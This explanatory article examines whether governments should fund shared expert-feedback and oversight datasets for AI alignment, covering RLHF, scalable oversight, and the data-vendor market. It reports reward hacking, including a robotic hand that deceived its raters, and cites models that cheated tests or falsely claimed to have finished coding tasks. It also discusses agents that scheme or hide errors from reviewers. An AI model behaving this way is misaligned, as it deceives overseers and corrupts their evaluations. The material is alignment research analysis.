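# Public funding of large expert feedback and oversight datasets for AI alignment

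## What expert feedback and oversight data are

Expert feedback and oversight datasets record qualified people judging the work of AI systems or trying to supervise it. AI companies already buy this data from specialist contractors to train their own models. One AI policy proposal is for governments to pay for large datasets of this kind and open them to anyone who works on alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. The term "expert data" covers several different things, and a single example helps to distinguish them.

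Suppose a 78-year-old man takes a blood thinner because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke, and he has just had a bleeding stomach ulcer. Restarting the drug raises the risk of more bleeding, but staying off it raises the risk of a stroke. A large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes two treatment plans. Plan A restarts the drug the next day at the old dose. Plan B treats the ulcer, tests the kidneys, which help clear the drug from the body, and restarts the drug after about a week. A physician reads both and prefers plan B. Her recorded preference is an expert judgment, or label. A label can also be a score, a correction or a written reason.

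### From a verdict to a training signal

Developers usually train a model on an expert's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a second model, the reward model, to human judgments, then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

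OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers to prompts. Further training on about 13,000 prompts with such answers taught GPT-3 to respond to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Next, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. Each ranking produces many comparisons, since four ranked outputs yield six pairs and nine yield thirty-six. The physician's choice of B over A is one such pair.

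The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, traces the training rule to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two plans, the probability that a judge prefers B is

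P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss, −log P, over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model initially scores plan A at 2 and plan B at 1. It then gives the physician's choice, plan B, a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Once training has swapped the two scores, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A high score therefore does not guarantee quality. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need only be better than its rival, and both may be wrong.

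In the last step the physician is no longer there. The language model writes fresh answers to prompts that carry no human label (31,000 of them at OpenAI), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and score, shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise was roughly

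r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and an optimiser that pushes hard enough will find the places where the approximation fails. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recall a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

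Two features of preference data matter for anyone building a shared dataset. First, the data reflect the judgments of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT mostly reflects the preferences of their own contractors and researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general. Second, the data become less useful as models change. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the compared outputs come from the same family of models as the one being trained, because each family writes differently, though he adds that the evidence for this is not well documented.

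### Tasks that a program can check, and tasks that it cannot

A program can grade some tasks without a physician or a reward model. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final figure from the answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's function on known cases. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers, for example, should return 55 for the tenth. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they package the tasks with their grader as reinforcement learning environments. Each check costs little money and can be repeated millions of times.

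No comparable program exists for the treatment plan. The patient's outcome takes weeks or months to appear, and even then it is weak evidence about which plan was better, because a patient who does well on plan A might have done just as well on plan B. Policy advice has the same problem on a larger scale. A government follows the advice or ignores it, no one sees what the other choice would have led to, and the effects arrive years later, mixed up with those of everything else.

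*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, nobody can specify exactly what makes a photograph contain a bus, but everybody can see whether it does. The institute uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A plainer name is hard-to-verify tasks, meaning tasks that have no reliable automatic check and on which people can be wrong in a consistent direction. Collecting more labels averages out physicians' random errors, but if most physicians share a mistaken belief about when to restart blood thinners, each additional label reinforces that mistake in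 the reward model.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment research is full of such tasks because researchers cannot observe what they most want to know, which is whether an advanced system will do serious harm once it is in use. They cannot safely run that test, so they measure substitutes, such as the system's honesty on test questions or the behaviour of small models deliberately made to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much the substitutes reveal about the real case. Combining the evidence is also difficult. Ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, but if all ten rely on one unproven theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. A reviewer who misses the shared assumption will be overconfident even if no single paper contains an error.

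### Expert judgments and written reasons

The first kind of data is the expert's verdict, with any explanation the expert attaches. A bare preference between two plans gives the least detail. A scale from "A much better" to "B much better" can also show how strong the preference is, although developers often reduce it to a simple choice before training. A rubric gives more detail. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, each rubric item has a criterion, a number of points that may be negative, and a note of whether the answer met the criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). For the man with the ulcer, one item might award five points for checking the kidneys before choosing a dose, and another might deduct eight for restarting the drug while he is still bleeding.

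Real projects combine these forms. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians each chose the better of two answers to a medical question, and the majority decided. A language model drafted a rubric to match their choice, a physician revised it, and a second physician audited the revision. The project did this for 7,034 questions, with 111 reviewers. An eye medicine study, *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), resembles the invented case. Clinicians compared a case write-up by AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with one by the case's human author, without knowing which was which. They then scored both on five criteria, including the treatment plan, and the researchers recorded each rater's rank, from resident to consultant.

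A written reason such as "The dose ignores his kidneys" identifies the fault in an answer and implies how to fix it, whereas a score of 40 out of 100 leaves the model to guess what went wrong. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built a training method around this difference. The task was to write plans for alignment experiments. A stronger AI model, standing in for a human expert, wrote a detailed critique of each plan and then scored it, and the researchers trained a weaker grading model to reproduce both the critique and the score. Using an AI model as the expert makes the set-up easy to run but leaves open how well the results apply to human experts.

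### Hard-to-verify tasks with a trusted answer

In the second kind of data, experts work on the task itself, so no model needs to have answered it yet. The physician and two colleagues take the ulcer case, look up what happened to the patient, and debate it until they agree on an answer. They decide to wait about a week before restarting the drug, adjust the dose for kidney function, and treat any plan that restarts it during active bleeding as unacceptable. The dataset stores the case, the question, the agreed answer and the reasons for it. Anyone can use the item to grade a model built later, or a person trying to supervise that model. These records stay useful longer than comparisons between two outputs, though medical opinion does change.

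A task on which human judgment goes wrong can still have a trusted answer, because a task can be hard for one person and manageable for another. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of trust. One is expertise, since a specialist can reliably judge some tasks that a layperson cannot. The other is time. If scientists settle a research question after a model's training data ends, people know the answer but the model has not seen it. Neither source helps with questions that no living expert can answer, so a dataset of this kind can only imitate the hardest cases.

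Some items must stay unpublished as a held-out set so that researchers can test models on material the models did not train on. A model trained on the physicians' answers can repeat them without being able to work them out.

### Records of people overseeing AI systems

The third kind comes from research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not judge well unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) aim for supervision that keeps working after models reach roughly human-level performance. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides, because a flaw should be easier to spot once an opponent has pointed it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in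 which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong. Other methods break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can check. Ye and Benton use "scalable oversight" for a different problem, in which experts could judge each output well but a model produces far more outputs than they can read.

Oversight methods are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the task, nobody can tell whether the method worked. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks where the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists or their writings. When they believe they have succeeded, the specialists check the results. In Cotra's medical example, which Bowman and colleagues also use, people without clinical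 training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or opening a medical book. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by the gap that remains between what non-experts achieve with the method and what experts achieve directly.

Specialists don't have to take part in these experiments. Bowman and colleagues replaced them with questions whose answers were already known, using the second kind of data to produce the third. They gave five people exam questions from specialised subjects and five others questions about a long story, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. The researchers then excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without the assistant, because the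 participants were meant to represent people who don't already know the answers.

In the ulcer case, a retired schoolteacher now reads the two plans, follows a debate about them between two AI systems, and picks plan A, saying she is 70 percent sure. The record includes who she is, what she knows of medicine, the help she received, the full text of the debate, her verdict, her confidence and the time she took. Her verdict is wrong according to the answer the physicians agreed on. A useful dataset would also include verdicts from comparable people who judged the same case with no help or with a single consultant. Without those, nobody could tell whether the debate misled her or she would have chosen plan A anyway.

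### Value learning

Value learning is the attempt to infer from human judgments or behaviour what an AI system ought to aim for. A reward model does a little of this. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates from an agent's behaviour what reward the agent seems to be pursuing. Lambert notes that the word "value" causes some confusion, because in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it usually means a moral principle. The physician's label shows why values in the moral sense are hard to infer. She may prefer plan B because she thinks it gives the man better odds overall, which is a medical claim, or because she considers a second bleed worse than a stroke, which is a ranking of harms that the patient himself might reverse. The label records only that she chose B. Lambert adds that preferences drift, perhaps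 even during a long labelling session, and that results in voting theory rule out any method of combining many people's preferences that meets every reasonable standard of fairness. Data for value learning can also concern conduct directly. The forum post *Idea* sketches a collection of scenarios involving very capable AI systems, with possible behaviours ranked by preference. For example, an AI that asks what people want might rank above one that describes its plans in misleading terms.

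### Public goods and additionality

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that others cannot be kept from using. Street lighting is the usual example. A dataset meets the first condition almost fully, since copying the physicians' verdicts leaves the original intact. Whether it meets the second depends on its owner, who can publish it on an open website, require a subscription, or use controlled access, which means releasing it only to approved users under stated conditions. A government that pays for a dataset still has to choose among these options. Held-out test items are an exception to the first condition, because each release makes it more likely that the answers will leak into a model's training data, after which the items test very little.

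Additionality is the amount of publicly funded work that would not have been produced without the funding. If a government buys 10,000 graded treatment plans and companies would have produced and published 6,000 of them anyway, the additionality is 4,000 plans, or 40 percent. The figure depends on what one counts. If the companies would have collected all 10,000 but kept them private, the government adds nothing to the total number of plans but adds 10,000 to the number that outside researchers can read.

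## The case for public funding

Supporters of public funding argue that expert feedback costs almost nothing to share once it has been collected. After physicians have graded 10,000 treatment plans, any number of research groups can download and use the grades. But a company that paid for the grades has little reason to share them, because its rivals would train on them too. Every outside group then has to hire its own physicians or do without the data.

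### How much data goes uncollected

A company buys expert judgments until the next batch is worth no more to it than the batch costs, ignoring what the batch would be worth to anyone else. Society would do better if buying continued until the next batch's combined value to everyone who could use it fell to its cost. If v(q) is the company's value for the q-th batch, w(q) the sum of everyone else's values, and c the cost of a batch, the company stops at v(q) = c, while the best stopping point for society is v(q) + w(q) = c.

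Suppose a batch of a thousand judgments costs $100,000, and the q-th batch is worth $300,000/q to a company, since each batch adds less than the one before. Ten university groups could also use the data, and the q-th batch is worth $50,000/q to each of them. The company buys three batches. No university group buys any, because even the first is worth only half its price to a single group. But the q-th batch is worth $800,000/q to all eleven users combined, so each of the first eight batches is worth at least its cost. Five of those eight are never collected, and only the company has the other three.

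A government could collect and publish all eight. Part of its money would replace the company's, since the company would no longer need its own three. The whole result depends on w(q). If outsiders have little use for the data, the gap nearly closes, and opponents of the proposal dispute how useful the data would be to outsiders.

The gap between public benefit and private return is especially wide for records of when a company's own raters were fooled. These records may help prevent an accident with another firm's system, but the company earns nothing from that, whereas it does earn money from labels that improve its product.

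Expert data is what economists call a "club good", like a subscription television channel, as long as its owner restricts access, though supporters of public funding sometimes call it a public good. Markets produce club goods because the owner can charge for access. The restrictions that keep university researchers out are also part of the reason companies pay for so much data. A supplier could even sell one batch to many customers and split the cost between them, provided that no buyer paid extra for exclusive use.

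The defensible argument for public funding is that markets produce plenty of expert data but little of it is shared, and they probably produce too little of the kinds that mainly help outsiders. There are exceptions, such as HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published. A company has some reason to publish a benchmark, because other laboratories' scores give it a comparison for its own, but publishing training labels has no such benefit.

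The terms of release matter as much as the money. If a government pays for physicians' verdicts but keeps them on its own servers, the data is no more public than if a company had bought it. To produce a public good, the government has to secure the right to publish the data, and the experts have to agree to let strangers read their written reasons. Both are much easier to settle before collection starts.

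### Errors that survive review

These arguments would apply to any useful dataset, and governments have paid for public AI datasets before. The reason to single out alignment comes from alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute explain it most fully.

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan, proposed by several researchers, in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents works with human researchers on an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, and they help assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues accept the plan's most important assumption, that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, but argue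 that the plan can still fail.

An assessment like this rests on judgments that are hard to verify, and an agent trained on people's verdicts learns their consistent mistakes. The reviewers who then check the agent's work share those mistakes, so they fail to catch the agent's errors.

Most sciences eventually repair this sort of damage. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected themselves less reliably. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because it could be exposed by the release of a dangerous system.

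Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI agents:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
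- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their mistakes tend to coincide.
- Agents produce research faster than people can read it carefully.
- Some of their eventual arguments may be beyond any human reader.

Existing models do turn in work that only looks complete, which supports part of this argument. On coding tasks that were impossible by design, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. But testers caught these cases because they knew the tasks had no solution, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The claim that errors will become undetectable is still a prediction based on how training works, and it's hard to see how anyone could confirm it directly, since any known error has already been detected.

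The problem of combining evidence is easier to make precise, using invented figures for the ten reassuring papers that rely on one unproven theory. Suppose each experiment gives a reassuring result 80 percent of the time if the system is safe and 40 percent if it is scheming. The two possibilities are equally likely before the experiments, and all ten results are reassuring. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent doubles the odds of safety ten times and puts the probability of scheming at about 0.1 percent.

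Now allow a one-in-five chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case the experiments come out reassuring 80 percent of the time whatever the system is like. The probability of scheming given the same ten results is then

(0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.17.

That is 17 percent, about 170 times the first figure, even though no paper contains an error. More papers built on the same theory would barely change the 17 percent. That figure depends almost entirely on the one-in-five estimate, which is someone's judgment.

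### Why expert approval is not enough

Bowkis and colleagues expect some benefit from choosing and training judges carefully, from interfaces that point reviewers to the important decisions, and from structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. But they doubt that training models on what better judges approve will be enough, because a model trained this way gets better at winning approval, whether or not its work is correct.

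They see two ways forward. One is generalisation, which means training a model on related tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design a better one. The model then learns only as much about honesty as the existing tests measure. Without some way to judge the new test, nobody can tell whether the skill carried over.

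The other is scalable oversight, in which people judge smaller pieces of the task. Some pieces are still matters of judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Current methods also rely on the pieces fitting together like steps in a proof. But in a safety assessment the pieces are probabilities that depend on one another, as the ten papers do. Debate does not yet handle this dependence well.

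Most of the follow-up projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest therefore need stand-in tasks with trusted answers. When specialists supply the answers, researchers can run sandwiching experiments to compare ways of helping non-specialists. Bowkis and colleagues want the stand-in tasks to involve interdependent evidence because they expect existing methods to fail on it.

Other answers come from research finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Researchers could take the draft documents, meeting notes and code from a completed project, give an agent the record up to some midpoint, and compare its continuation with people's. In other proposed projects, non-experts would work through finished problems in differently organised teams with AI agents, or one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team used AI to help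 find them. Another proposal is to study the problem of combining evidence by testing agents' predictions on sets of linked events.

Finished research is an imperfect test. The published results may be wrong, and because each new model has a later training cutoff, a finished project stops being a fair test once its results enter the training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models because more finished research is missing from their training data, but conclusions about weak models may not carry over to strong ones.

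### What a government should buy

Bowkis and colleagues propose research projects and do not say who should pay for the data, but their warning affects what data a government should buy. A government that took it seriously would spend only a small part of its money on expert preferences for direct training, which companies already buy. It would pay specialists to settle the answers to hard tasks, and non-specialists to attempt the same tasks with and without help. It would also pay research groups to keep and share the notes and abandoned drafts from finished projects.

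The AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda calls for research on raters who know less than the model they are judging, and this research needs datasets that record more than which of two answers a rater preferred. To test whether giving more weight to confident raters improves the training signal, researchers need each rater's confidence as well as the verdict. They need several people's verdicts on each item to test whether pooling helps, and a record of what people thought before they talked to test whether discussion improves judgment. The agenda also covers raters who ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically, and human auditors whose attention lapses as they look for rare sabotage in activity that is almost all innocent.

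The institute asks for experiments, though, so supporters of a shared dataset have to explain why separate grants for each experiment would not be enough. Part of their answer is cost. Rishub's *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm*, a funding request for a small oversight project, reports that the project's earlier phase received $18,000. Experiments with people recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid study participants, made up 90 percent of that phase's costs, and running the AI models made up the other 10 percent. For the next phase, Rishub budgeted $15,000 out of $30,000 for human experiments. One small project proves little about the field, but where people cost more than computing, every team that recruits from scratch repeats the largest expense.

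A shared dataset would save only part of that expense, because only some of its records can be reused. Researchers can reuse the tasks, the specialists' answers, and the judgments of people who had no help, which serve as a baseline for any later method. But the record of a person's conversation with an AI assistant is tied to that assistant, so researchers have to run new sessions with people to test a new oversight method or model. A public dataset would therefore make oversight experiments cheaper, but a government would still have to fund new ones.

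### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, already combines public and private money for this field. That was a large sum by the field's standards. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year at around $12 million. Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's main backer.

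In February 2026 the fund grew to £27 million and made its first 60 grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and reviewers invited full proposals for 101 of them. Roughly one application in thirteen succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects. Recipients can also get computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers.

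The UK government shares the cost of the fund with public bodies in Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. CIFAR (2025), the research organisation through which Canada takes part, put the Canadian contribution at up to $1 million and Amazon's computing credits at up to £5 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, explained that the company contributed because independent teams are needed to test different assumptions and approaches. The same reasoning supports public data, but OpenAI contributed money, and the announcement mentions no contribution of expert data.

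The institute's announcement lists the fields of the funded projects, including cognitive science, but does not break down spending, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million pays for human judgments. It describes three projects, none of which is a data collection. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are working on a more predictable training algorithm. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced a fourth grant, which pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when they are being tested. These grants mostly pay for researchers' time and ideas. Cognitive scientists with grants may well be paying participants, but neither the call nor the announcement provides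 for a shared collection of their results.

A single large dataset would also strain the fund's normal limit of £1 million per grant, although the fund's web page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, allows for "higher value projects in the future". Uncertainty about future funding is a bigger difficulty. In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August the institute had closed applications and described a similar programme that year as "unlikely", though it expected to run other academic grants. Tasks built from finished research need replacing as models' training cutoffs advance, so a funder that might not return the following year is poorly placed to supply them.

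## The case that private suppliers already meet the need

Companies already sell expert data, so a government has reason to pay for it only if alignment researchers cannot get what they need from those companies. In 2022, two prospective founders looked into a similar question while planning a company that would produce human data for alignment. They spent about half a summer on the plan, interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, and then dropped the idea, explaining why in a forum post, *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*.

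Many of the researchers already had a supplier they liked. Surge AI, then a young data-labelling company, worked well enough to leave a newcomer little to improve on. The researchers found collecting human data laborious whoever supplied it. A researcher has to decide what to ask, write instructions that strangers will all read the same way, check the first answers for misunderstandings and start again. A supplier can take over recruiting and payroll, but much of the remaining work is deciding what the experiment is about. By one estimate, data collection took about 60 percent of the effort of the team behind WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that answered questions by searching the web. The founders concluded that a funder who wanted more alignment data should give money to researchers, who could then buy it from existing companies.

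These interviews are the most direct test of demand so far, and they are evidence against setting up a new public supplier. They are weaker evidence against a free public dataset, because a researcher who is satisfied with Surge may still prefer free data. The sample was also only fifteen people, and those with an opinion of Surge had probably been able to afford it. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and the industry has changed a great deal since its release.

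### The vendors in 2026

Mercor, now one of the largest vendors, did not exist in the summer of 2022. In the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes an early market in which crowdsourced workers mostly wrote sample answers or picked the better of two. From about 2024, the AI labs wanted lawyers, doctors and bankers who could build realistic tasks and write the rules for grading them. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research group SOMO of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling.

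The vendors are private companies, and most of what is known about their size comes from their executives or from investors. The Mercor figures come from Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, and from a post by him that appears in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The Handshake figures come from a podcast interview with its chief executive, Garrett Lord, which the Chinese technology site Huxiu covered in *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, gives figures for the other three.

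| Vendor | Reported revenue | Reported pool of workers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion a year, at the latest monthly rate | More than 5 million experts | Chief executive, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | About 1 million annotators | Investor research |
| Handshake | About $1 billion a year from AI data | Drawn from a network of 30 million users | Chief executive, August 2026 |
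| Scale AI | About $870 million in 2024 | No figure given | Investor research |
| Turing | About $300 million a year, around early 2025 | More than 3 million developers | Investor research |

The table's figures are from different years, so it doesn't rank the companies. Surge has probably grown since 2024. Reuters also put its annual revenue above $1 billion, but SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the report relied on unnamed sources.

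Both columns of figures make the businesses look larger than they are. The revenue figures for Mercor and Handshake are gross, so they include money passed on to experts. Huxiu reports that Handshake pays out 60 to 70 percent and keeps about $300 million. The pools count everyone a vendor could call on, and few of those people are working at any one time. In his Sequoia talk, Foody put Mercor's total at 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter of 2026. That averages half an hour for each of the five million experts in its pool, and equals the hours of roughly 4,800 people working full time. Contrary Research's count of just over 30,000 active Mercor contractors in October 2025 is a better guide to the workforce than the five million.

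Even if the smaller figures are right, a research group that wants physicians to grade treatment plans has far more choice than it had in 2022. It may not need to approach a specialist vendor. Arends describes an Amazon service that lets businesses that buy cloud computing also hire labelling workers from recommended suppliers.

### Who buys the data

Most of the money for private suppliers comes from a few companies. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91 percent of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Surge AI*, an estimate by the investor research firm Sacra, attributes Surge's growth mainly to about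 12 leading laboratories.

Vendors that depend on so few buyers can lose them quickly. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and according to Contrary Research, OpenAI and Google stopped using the company because Meta competes with them. Meta later paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The article also reports that Mercor expects model makers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with AI start-ups and large corporations making up the difference. The forecast doesn't mention universities or safety institutes. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, cites two unnamed people who say Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese developers.

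The laboratories could recruit their own experts, which would shrink the market that outside researchers rely on, but there is little sign of this so far. Foody says that some companies try to build the whole operation themselves but that the leading laboratories work with partners. As a vendor he has an interest in saying so, though Mercor's sales support his claim. OpenAI needed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that it now has thousands. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that internal documents suggest a single project can involve more than 10,000, and two of the workers interviewed had come through Mercor. Meta's stake in Scale is the clearest move towards ownership, but Meta did not buy the whole company. The laboratories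 disclose too little to show what share of the work their own employees do.

### Buyers without money

Supporters of public funding can accept all this and reply that vendors serve buyers with money. Foody says some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At the $2,000 a task he gives as an example, an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would buy about 300, with nothing left for salaries. An academic group could do useful work with much cheaper material than these elaborate tasks set in simulated workplaces. Rishub's budget for human experiments was $15,000, but vendors design their products around the needs of their largest customers.

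The largest customers also want exclusivity. Much of Mercor's business is custom data. Foody says separate teams build this data for individual customers, who then own it. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's contractors sign confidentiality agreements and assign their rights in the work. An outside researcher therefore can't buy a copy of what OpenAI commissioned, or ask the physicians who wrote it to share their reasoning.

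Mercor sells some datasets to several customers, and says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars building them. Foody says it does this because it makes no sense for ten laboratories each to build the same thing, which is much the same argument that supporters make for public data. Micro1, a smaller competitor, also sells ready-made datasets, and its gross margins on them reach 80 to 90 percent, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a TechCrunch report.

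In the earlier example, the q-th $100,000 batch is worth $300,000/q to a company and $50,000/q to each of ten university groups. Suppose a vendor charges everybody the same price and the company does not insist on exclusive use. At $50,000/q all eleven buy, and the vendor takes in $550,000/q, more than the $300,000/q it could get from the company alone. It covers its costs on the first five batches, and the universities get all five. Without shared sales, the company collected three batches and kept them to itself, while the best number for society was eight. Shared sales therefore close a good part of the gap without any public money.

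That result assumes that the university groups can pay what the data is worth to them. If each has only $20,000/q to spend, selling to everyone brings in $220,000/q. The vendor then earns more by charging the company $300,000/q and ignoring the universities, and it stops after three batches. A discounted price for academics would solve the problem, as it often does with software, if the vendor thought such small accounts worth the trouble. Otherwise the researchers go without data that already exists and would benefit them.

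Live experiments with human overseers are harder to buy ready-made. A researcher testing debate needs participants at an agreed time, some of them assigned to work unaided, and software that runs the AI debaters and records everything. Services such as Prolific already recruit ordinary participants. For specialists, the closest product is an hourly service in which a vendor supplies the experts and the customer organises the work. Foody says that Mercor does a little of this but that it is now less of a focus. Even with participants available, each research group has to build its own software and design its own comparison groups, and vendors have little reason to provide these for customers funded by small grants.

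### A shared dataset or a research budget

If the obstacle is money, the simplest remedy is to give researchers a budget and let them buy the data themselves, as the two founders preferred. In the example, raising each university group's budget to what the data is worth to it brings back the five batches, and no official has to decide what to collect. Researchers know which cases their experiments need and can change what they order if the first results disappoint. A public body that commissions one large dataset has to guess what researchers will want a year or two later, and if it guesses badly, it will have paid for thousands of graded treatment plans that nobody uses.

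Budgets also have a weakness, which the WebGPT estimate helps to show. If most of the effort lies in designing the task and checking the answers, every team that receives a grant has to repeat that work, whereas a finished dataset spares later users from it. Suppose five teams would each spend 60 days collecting similar data, or 300 days in all. If one team instead collects it for everyone in 60 days, the five save time overall as long as each needs fewer than 48 days to adapt the data to its own question. A dataset that has to suit five teams will probably take longer to design. If it takes 150 days, the five save time only if each can adapt it in fewer than 30 days.

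The better remedy depends on how similar the researchers' needs are. Hard cases with trusted answers, and records of people's unaided attempts at them, are reusable, so they are the strongest candidates for a shared dataset. Sharing them would also let researchers compare results on the same cases. Researchers who need preference labels or sessions with a particular AI assistant are better off with a budget.

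A government could also combine the two. The Alignment Project already gives grants large enough to include some data, and a funder could require recipients to publish whatever data they buy. That should be possible with custom data, since Foody says the customer owns it. A vendor that sells the same ready-made dataset to several laboratories won't want it published, but a government might pay the vendor to license it to all academic researchers. This could cost much less than collecting new data, because the vendor has already paid for the collection. However, the data would still be what commercial laboratories wanted.

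### What would show unmet demand

The vendors' revenue and the Alignment Project's 800 applications do not show whether alignment researchers are short of data. The revenue reflects what laboratories will pay, and the applicants may have wanted salaries or computing time. Better evidence would not be hard to collect.

Someone could repeat the 2022 interviews with a wider group, including academics who have never bought expert data. Interviewers could ask which project they last abandoned or shrank because of the cost of human judgments, and what price they were quoted. This would be more useful than asking whether they want more data, because almost anyone would say yes to something free. The Alignment Project could check the budgets it has already received to see how many applicants asked for data, what kind, and how often reviewers cut it. Vendors' minimum order sizes would show whether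 small buyers can buy from them at all.

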